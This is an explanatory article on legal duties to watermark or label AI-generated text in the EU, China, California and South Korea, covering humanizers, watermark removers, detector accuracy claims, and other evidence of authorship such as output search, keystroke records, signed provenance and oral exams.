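A provider doesn't have to mark text when its system only helps with "standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission treats grammar correction, spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt, but not summaries, or paraphrases that go beyond minor corrections. The rule also doesn't cover source code or the comments in it.

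The exemption for translation matters to people who write in a second language. On the Commission's reading, EU law doesn't require the watermark that Claude adds to its translations. The law doesn't forbid the watermark either. A company would have trouble switching it off for translations alone, since the same chatbot might translate one paragraph and write the next.

The Act also requires marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Providers don't have to use a method that is still experimental. But a small company isn't excused from using an established one because it lacks the skill or money, since the Commission applies the same test of feasibility to every provider. Providers also have to update their marks as the technology improves.

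Publishers don't have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking facts. A spellcheck or a quick approval doesn't count. The Commission also wants the public to be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility.

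This exception could remove the label from a large share of AI-written news, because most newspapers already have editors. The case for it is that readers mainly need protection from text nobody has checked. But it also means that readers can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the article, and many say they want to know.

Humanizing can cancel the exception. If someone uses AI to reword an article after the editor has approved it, the European Commission treats the result as AI text again, so the publisher has to label it or repeat the review. The rule is sensible because humanizers often change numbers and quotations. A marketer who runs an approved article on diets and disease through a humanizer, then publishes it without a label or another review, would probably break the law.

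### Dates and fines

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Systems released on or after 2 August had to comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

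The transition has therefore just ended. It never applied to publishers, who have had to label unreviewed AI text since August. They don't have to label articles they published before then, but they must label an article that AI wrote in July if they published it in September.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a small humanizer vendor with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

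National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A humanizer that runs on another company's model would normally fall to a national authority. Anyone who suspects a violation, including a university, can complain to a national authority.

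### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act doesn't specify how to mark text. The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It distinguishes text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document, from "free-form" text, which is only a sequence of characters. Under the code, text inside a file needs both signed metadata and a watermark, while free-form text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata.

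Companies that sign must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most essays and articles are longer than that, but many emails, social media posts and product reviews are not.

Companies may also keep logs of what their chatbots write and check suspicious text against them. An early draft of the code required logs "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version makes them optional. This is a real concession, because logs could identify some text that has lost its watermark. Keeping logs also means storing what people generate, so the code requires limits on how long companies keep them.

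Companies have to test their marks against common changes, including swapping in synonyms or look-alike letters, paraphrasing and repeated translation, and against deliberate attempts to remove or forge them. But Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum detection rate, so a company might comply with a watermark that rarely survives a paraphrase, as long as no established method does much better. They also judge "forensic" detection, which looks for signs of AI in text that carries no mark, too immature to meet the legal standard. Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work this way, so a chatbot company can't rely on them in place of a watermark.

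Detection tools have to be free for most users. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not universities, journalists, researchers or regulators. Companies may also restrict watermark checks on free-form text to verified experts while those checks remain unreliable.

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, where the Commission says that detection must be available to people who might see the content. The code offers a partial remedy for a student accused of using AI. Users can ask for a signed, timestamped record of a result that includes a digital fingerprint of the text they checked. A university could give that record to the student, who could then at least confirm that it had tested the right version of the essay.

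Companies also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can let one service send a text to several companies' detectors, add a public signal that shows which detector to use, or build a shared tool. A teacher might then make one request instead of separate ones to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed, according to the European Commission. 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Those that signed the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. IBM didn't sign it either, though some accounts list it as a signatory. Undetectable AI, StealthGPT, QuillBot and Grammarly aren't on the list either.

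Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show regulators in some other way that their marks are good enough. The Commission warns that these companies may face more requests for information.

### Does a humanizer have to mark its own output?

Most humanizers that rewrite text with a language model probably have to mark their output in the EU. The EU AI Act doesn't mention humanizers, so this depends on whether they meet the general conditions in Article 50(2).

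Under the EU AI Act, a tool built on a language model is an AI system, and a vendor that sells it in the EU under its own name is a provider, even if another company trained the model. An article spinner that swaps words from a fixed list may fall outside the Act, since it follows rules that a person wrote.

The tool also has to generate or manipulate text. The European Commission defines manipulation as altering existing content, whether a person or a machine made it. Humanizing an essay therefore counts as manipulation even if a student wrote it without AI.

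A vendor's best defense is the editing exception. Vendors claim that their humanizers keep the meaning, and the Commission's example of text that needs a mark is a paraphrase that changes "style, structure and meaning", so a vendor could argue that its tool changes only the first two. But elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that editing goes too far if it materially affects "meaning, style or intent", so a large change of style would be enough to rule out the exception. The Act also refers to altering the input "or the semantics thereof", which suggests that a tool that replaces most of the words can fall outside the exception even if it keeps the meaning.

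The defense is even weaker for tools that change facts or quotations, as every commercial humanizer in Wang and colleagues' audit did. Grammarly's spellchecker clearly qualifies for the exception. A product that offers both functions would have to mark the rewritten text but not the corrected text.

If this reading is right, a vendor has to add its own mark and provide a way to detect it. Undetectable AI offers an AI detector, but a detector that only estimates AI use from style wouldn't be enough, at least under the code. The vendor could instead rely on a watermark from the company whose model it uses. A humanizer that runs on a current Claude model would normally produce text with Claude's watermark, even while removing another chatbot's watermark. A vendor that uses OpenAI's models would have to switch the watermark on, because it is off by default for API customers.

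A humanizer could obey the law by watermarking its output and still fool today's detectors, because Pangram and Turnitin judge style and can't read a secret watermark. But the watermark would undermine the product, because a university with access to a detector that reads it could identify the text. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to ignore the rule, argue that the editing exception covers them, or stop selling in the EU.

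Some humanizers are stored instructions that people reuse in a chatbot. Siqi Chen's Humanizer plugin, for example, is mainly a set of instructions for Claude Code. The marking duty falls on Anthropic because it supplies the system that writes the text. The instructions alone are probably not an AI system.

### Are watermark removers illegal?

Article 50 doesn't prohibit removing a watermark. A remover that rewrites text with a language model probably has to mark the new version, for the same reasons as a humanizer. One that only deletes hidden characters or metadata generates no text, so Article 50(2) is unlikely to apply. A free license doesn't exempt a complete AI system, but it can exempt a separate component. A hobby project may not count as placed on the market.

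Under a stricter rule, companies that have signed the code may not offer or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable marks. The rule doesn't bind independent developers of removers, who haven't signed, but it might matter more for the companies that distribute their tools. Microsoft, for example, has signed and owns GitHub, which hosts Watermarks Remover. It is unclear whether hosting someone else's code counts as offering it. The European Commission generally treats hosting services as outside Article 50, though it encourages them to preserve marks.

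The code also requires companies to ban users from removing metadata, but this ban doesn't mention watermarks. It therefore gives companies no reason to act against a user who paraphrases a plain-text essay, although they may prohibit this in their own terms.

### China's labels

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require chatbots and AI writing services to show a visible label, such as a notice at the start or end of a text. If a service lets users copy or download the text, the copy must include the label. The service must also put a hidden label with the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them.

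A visible label is much easier for readers to understand than a watermark, but anyone can delete the label. The Measures therefore prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and providing tools or services that help others to do so. EU law has no equivalent ban for independent developers.

A service may lawfully supply unlabeled text if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it, but the service has to keep records for at least six months. People who post AI text online have to declare it. Platforms check the metadata for a hidden label and add their own notice if they find one. If they find other signs of AI, they mark the post as suspected AI content.

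It is less certain how far the ban applies to services that lower a thesis's "AI rate". A service that strips the notice from a chatbot's essay and rewords it to hide its origin would be an obvious target, but one that rewords a student's own writing removes no label, because there was none. Customers may use the same software for either purpose, so an authority would have to show what the tool was for, or that the vendor knew how people used it.

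### US disclosure laws

California's AI Transparency Act defines generative AI broadly enough to include systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties cover only images, video and audio. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in the media their systems generate. Legislators moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's rules start, but did not extend these duties to text.

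As a result, OpenAI can leave ordinary ChatGPT text unmarked in California without breaking this law. Leaving text out of the law is easier to defend than leaving out photographs would be, because photographs are easier to mark. But it means Californian universities have only the marks that companies choose to add.

California regulates one narrow kind of text, messages to patients about their clinical information. Since January 2025, clinics and other health providers that use generative AI to write these messages have had to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person. They don't need the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The EU has a similar exception for human review, although an unchecked error could have more serious consequences in a message to a patient.

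The table compares the three main laws.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI-generated text | Yes | Yes | No |
| What providers must add | A machine-readable mark | A visible label and hidden metadata | Hidden disclosures in other media |
| Who must tell readers | Publishers of unreviewed text on public matters | Anyone who posts AI content online | Nobody, for text |
| General ban on removal tools | No | Yes, if the removal is malicious | No rule for text |

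South Korea's rules are closer to those of the EU and China. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of generative AI to indicate that their output, including text, is AI-generated. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### Claims about accuracy

Consumer protection law can apply even where no law requires a label. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading customers by advertising its AI detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, not much better than a coin toss.

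The FTC also alleged that the detector's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado said its training had covered blog posts and Wikipedia entries too. Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The order doesn't impose a fine, but it bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify eligible customers.

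The order binds only Workado, but the ban on deceptive advertising applies to other companies too. An accuracy figure alone can mislead even when it is true. If people wrote 98 of 100 test texts, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. A useful claim would include the detection rate, the false positive rate and the kinds of text tested.

The same principle covers humanizers. If StealthGPT's claim to strip watermarks is false, for example, the company may have deceived its customers. EU law also prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. But these rules don't stop a vendor from selling a tool that hides AI use, as long as the vendor describes it honestly.

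In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its software could produce detailed fake reviews. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering review generation. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, saying that the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. A similar case against a humanizer looks unlikely for now, though the Workado case shows that a company could still face action for false advertising.

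### Are weak marks worth requiring?

The best argument for requiring marks that are easy to remove is that many people don't try to remove them, judging by how much undisguised AI text appears in newspapers and journals. Even if some texts lose their watermarks, researchers could use the rest to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated, and platforms could use them to find accounts that post AI text in bulk.

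A legal duty to mark AI text also makes a company less likely to lose users to rivals that don't mark theirs. Worry about losing users this way helped delay OpenAI's watermark. Because the EU's standard rises with the state of the art, companies also have a reason to develop better watermarks.

Critics reply that the burden falls on people who follow the rules. Someone who openly uses Claude to reword a report may get marked text, while someone who hides AI use with a humanizer that adds no mark does not. Chatbot companies also have to pay for watermarking and free detection, which vendors of evasion tools may avoid by ignoring the same law. This is a good argument for enforcing Article 50(2) against humanizers but a weaker one for abolishing marks, because without marks honest users would still face detectors that rely on style and give no reason for a result.

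The more serious objection is that readers may take "no watermark found" to mean "written by a person". Suppose a reader checks 1,000 articles, 300 of them AI-generated. If 180 of those came from chatbots with watermarks, and the detector finds 80% of the marks, it flags 144 AI articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags seven of the 700 human articles, so about 95% of the flags are right. But a reader who assumed that people wrote the 849 unflagged articles would be wrong about 156 of them, or 18%, even if nobody had used a humanizer.

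A positive result can mislead too. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites an experiment, presented in 2024, in which researchers at ETH Zurich learned enough from a watermarked model's public interface to forge its mark on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50. This is a reason not to treat a mark as proof, though it doesn't show that anyone can forge the watermarks now in Claude or ChatGPT.

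United Nations University also objects that a professor, hiring manager or court may act on a result without reading Anthropic's warning that a mark doesn't prove authorship. It adds that Article 50(2) doesn't require anyone to prevent this. The code does require results to be easy to understand and, where feasible, to show whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another method. Restricting text checks to experts may also prevent some mistakes, but neither measure governs what a university does with the result.

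Weak marks are therefore worth requiring for measuring AI text and finding it in bulk, where individual mistakes matter less, but they are much harder to justify as a basis for punishing someone. Article 50 has no rule for the people who use the detection results. Lawmakers could keep the marking duty and add one, such as a ban on penalizing a student or employee because of a watermark alone.

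## What other evidence can show who wrote a text?

Evidence about who wrote a text can also come from outside its wording. A chatbot company may have kept a copy of what its model wrote, and a word processor may have saved the history of an essay's edits. A publisher can digitally sign an article, and a student can answer questions about an essay. Humanizers weaken this evidence less than they weaken a detector's score, but none of it directly shows who composed the words.

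### Searching a chatbot's past answers

Krishna and colleagues, who built the paraphraser DIPPER, also proposed a defense against it in 2023. The company behind a chatbot stores every answer the chatbot gives. When a teacher submits an essay, a program compares it with all the stored answers and keeps the highest similarity score. It reports a match if that score is above a threshold T:

max similarity(essay, stored answer) > T

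An essay copied straight from the chatbot gets the maximum score. A paraphrase scores lower but should still resemble the original answer, because it keeps most of the content.

The team tested this on 15 million passages that a language model had written in the style of books and 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. In a smaller test on answers from GPT-2, it found 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased texts, compared with 55.8% for a green-list watermark.

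The search worked better with BM25, a standard method that matches words and gives extra weight to rare ones, than with embeddings, which compare meanings. A paraphrase of an essay on the First World War can replace "caused" with "led to", but a rare word like "Sarajevo" is hard to replace.

A real chatbot produces far more text than the team could test. They estimated that ChatGPT's 2 billion monthly visits in 2023 would add about 5 terabytes a month, roughly what a portable hard disk holds. That much storage is cheap, but a larger database contains more accidental matches. When the Wikipedia database grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. If the rate kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in passages, it would be about 63% at 2 billion. The same calculation gives about 95% for books. Searching only text from the weeks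 when students were working on an assignment would help, though thousands of them might have asked a chatbot the same question.

Repeated rewriting is a bigger problem. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection by 75%. *SEFD* (2024) proposes adding suspected AI texts to the database, so that each new paraphrase can be matched to a more similar text. This assumes the detector receives the original before the paraphrases, but a university usually receives only the final version.

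Even a perfect match between a text and a chatbot's stored output doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the text. Suppose a student writes an essay alone and asks ChatGPT to correct the commas. ChatGPT returns the whole essay with a few changes, and the company stores that version. Such light editing would leave little watermark, but a search would find a near-perfect match and wrongly suggest that the student cheated, unless the company also checked what the student had pasted in. Famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address can also cause false matches, because a chatbot may have recited them to another user. Krishna and colleagues suggest catching these cases by searching the model's training data as well.

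The company has to search all its users' conversations to check one essay, and someone with access could learn what those conversations contain by searching repeatedly. The team suggests admitting only trusted users such as college teachers, limiting the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. Data protection law may also limit what a company can store. A search covers only one company's chatbots, so it can't find text from a rival's chatbot or from an open-weight model on someone's own computer. The EU's code of practice leaves logging optional, so companies also have to choose to offer searches.

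### Records of the writing process

Teachers can get some evidence without a chatbot company's help by checking a document's version history for pasted text. But Kirtland Community College's *Using Google Docs to Detect AI Usage* acknowledges that students can get around this check with more work.

Other products record more of the writing process. Revision History's *Built for teachers* describes a browser extension that shows how many edits a student made, how long they spent writing and what they pasted, and can replay the writing as a video. A keystroke log is even more detailed, recording when each key was pressed and released, where the cursor was and how the text changed.

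Honest writers can look suspicious in all of these records. Someone who drafts by hand will later type up finished sentences, and someone who drafts in another program may paste them in. In ASCD's *Grading Writing Just Got Weird*, a teacher requires access to every draft of a major project but admits this helps less when a student scraps everything at 1 a.m. the night before the deadline.

### Telling composing from copying

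Autotypers get around checks for pasted text by entering a finished essay gradually. They also add fake typos, deletions and revisions, according to The Star. One of them, Duey.ai, promises customers that "The document looks like you wrote it."

Researchers have looked for signs that a typist was composing a text rather than copying one. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) started with 4,992 essays that paid online workers wrote before ChatGPT's release. Workers then copied out 500 of the better essays. A classifier distinguished writing from copying with 99% accuracy. Writers paused more before words and sentences than copyists did, and they inserted, deleted and revised more. But the test didn't include autotypers, programs that type out text while faking some of these signs.

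Results from a real exam are much weaker. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, used data from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 41% of the copied answers. If 50 of 1,000 test takers copied, it would flag about 21 of them, along with nine or ten honest ones. The copied answers also came from people Duolingo had already caught, so the classifier might do worse on more careful cheaters.

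At the same threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest test takers in Northern America, 1.5% in Southern Asia and 2.8% in Eastern Asia. Niu and colleagues call the differences small, but honest test takers in Eastern Asia were about 12 times as likely to be flagged as those in Northern America. The classifier doesn't use the words people type, so it avoids the vocabulary bias of some AI detectors, but it evidently has a different bias. The researchers recommend that a person review every flag.

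Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes using pauses in typing as evidence that may be harder to fake. People composing a text tend to pause longer before difficult wording, while people copying one type at a steadier pace. The correlation between difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and under 0.15 for copying. A classifier that used an approximation of this measure and six other measures had an AUROC of 0.83 against a mixture of copying and forged typing, so it would rank a fake session as more genuine than a real one about one time in six.

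Condrey, whose company works on this kind of verification, acknowledges that forged timing can fool older keystroke checks almost every time. The case that the new measure will hold up better rests mostly on argument. None of these three studies tested a commercial autotyper, so they don't show how often a typing record would expose one.

Typing records also work poorly for some writers. Condrey says the method might misjudge people writing in a second language, slow typists, people with motor impairments and screen reader users, among others. People who dictate their first draft leave no keystroke record of it.

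Keystrokes and mouse movements can also identify people. Niu and colleagues also built a system that uses them to find helpers who take the test for several customers. It recognized 89% of pairs of tests taken by the same person, with a false positive rate of 1%. A university that collected keystrokes to check essays could also learn to recognize students by their typing. Condrey suggests rounding the keystroke timings to make this harder, but only estimated how much it would help.

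### Signed statements of origin

Some products turn a typing record into a certificate. Proof of Human's *Cryptographically verify human authorship in Google Docs™* advertises "mathematical proof of human effort". Cryptography can show that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but not that the record was accurate. If an autotyper fooled the monitoring software, the product would certify a false record.

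Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, has the same limit. A signer makes statements about a text, such as which program produced it, bundles them with a digital fingerprint of the text, and signs the bundle with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the statements nor the text has changed. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in the result depends on the signer's identity.

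C2PA's earlier guidance treated text as a format that couldn't hold the signed record, so the record had to be stored separately. The current standard also allows the record to be placed in a web page's code, in a marked block inside a structured file, or in invisible characters at the end of plain text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

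The invisible characters should survive copying and pasting, unlike ordinary file metadata. But retyping the text or running it through software that deletes hidden characters would erase the record. In January 2026, Constable and Hadley also objected in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines how computers store characters. They suggested that the EU's marking rules might be driving the urgency. The EU's code of practice ended up requiring signed metadata only for text inside files.

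A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, which links the signature to what was in front of the lens. Writing has no equivalent, because a keyboard registers which keys someone presses but not where the words came from. If a student signed a chatbot's essay or a newspaper signed an AI-written article, the signature would still be valid, because it shows who vouches for the text, not who composed it.

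A signature is still useful to readers who want to know whether an article really came from a particular newspaper, because a forger who imitates the newspaper's style can't sign with its key. A chatbot company could also sign a statement that its model generated a text. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, the company intends to extend its provenance signals to text, but those signals don't identify who created something.

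### Oral questioning and supervised writing

A teacher can also ask students to explain their work. At New York University, instructors on a course about AI products found that many students who had submitted good written analyses couldn't explain a single decision in them. The instructors then introduced an oral exam in which an AI voice agent questioned each student about their own project and then about a case from the course (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026, *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*). The exam took an average of 22 minutes for the 36 students in autumn 2025 and 30 minutes for the 37 in spring 2026.

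Cost has been the main obstacle to oral exams. A half-hour exam with two human examiners, each paid $25 an hour, would cost $25, while the AI version costs about $3.40 at full price. Instructors also need four to eight hours to prepare the questions and marking criteria.

Three language models marked each transcript, then revised their marks after reading one another's reasoning. Before this exchange, all three gave the same mark on a given criterion 29% of the time in autumn and 49% in spring. Afterwards, they agreed 74% and 86% of the time. The figures from after the exchange probably overstate the exam's reliability, because models that see each other's marks may simply converge. The instructors' marks for the autumn exams were more generous than those of the stricter models, and the team hasn't compared the system's marks with blind marks from experts.

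In autumn, 33% of surveyed students agreed that the AI felt like a fair evaluator, and 83% found the exam more stressful than a written one. In spring, after the team had fixed problems such as the agent asking several questions at once, 56% agreed that the AI felt fair and 63% found the exam more stressful. One student said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than their usual exams.

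Most students agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but a student could understand and explain a chatbot's essay after studying it carefully. A nervous student might also struggle to explain an essay they wrote themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't compare students known to have written their work with students known to have used AI, so their results give no error rate for catching AI use. Such a test is also less reliable if it takes place long after submission.

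University of Southern Queensland (2026) recommends a gentler format, in which students submit an annotated draft and then talk to the teacher for five minutes about, for example, one source and one revision. It warns that using oral exams as interrogations may replace an integrity problem with a fairness problem.

Supervised writing is the most direct check, because someone watches the student write. But a timed test can't replace a research project, and supervision has to cover the screen as well as the room. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A’s* (2025) describes a Los Angeles teacher whose struggling students suddenly did well on tests. One of them later showed him a visual search tool built into their browser. Remote supervision can also miss copying. Duolingo records video and monitors test takers' screens, yet Niu and colleagues collected 12,000 copied answers from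 less than seven months of tests.

### Proof, burden and surveillance

| Evidence | What it can show | Who does most of the work | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of past answers | A chatbot produced a very similar text | The chatbot company | All users' chatbot answers |
| Writing record | The text appeared gradually, with edits | The writer, who has to keep the record | Drafts, working hours and sometimes every keystroke |
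| Signed statement | Who vouches for this exact text | The signer | The signer's identity |
| Oral questioning | The student understands the work | Examiners and students | Little in person; audio and often video if automated |
| Supervised writing | The student can write such a text unaided | Supervisors and students | Behavior during the test, plus the screen if remote |

Searching past answers requires the accuser to find evidence of AI use. Requiring a writing record instead makes students prove they didn't use AI, although the ombudsman for England and Wales puts the burden of proof on the university. Requiring a record also means monitoring every student for weeks to catch a few, some of whom will use autotypers.

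Writing records are easier to justify when students can choose whether to show them. A student wrongly flagged by a detector could show weeks of drafts, and nobody would have to treat a missing record as a sign of guilt. A teacher who doubted the drafts could ask why a paragraph moved or a source disappeared. The real author might not remember every change, but a student who used an autotyper would have to explain revisions that the program invented.
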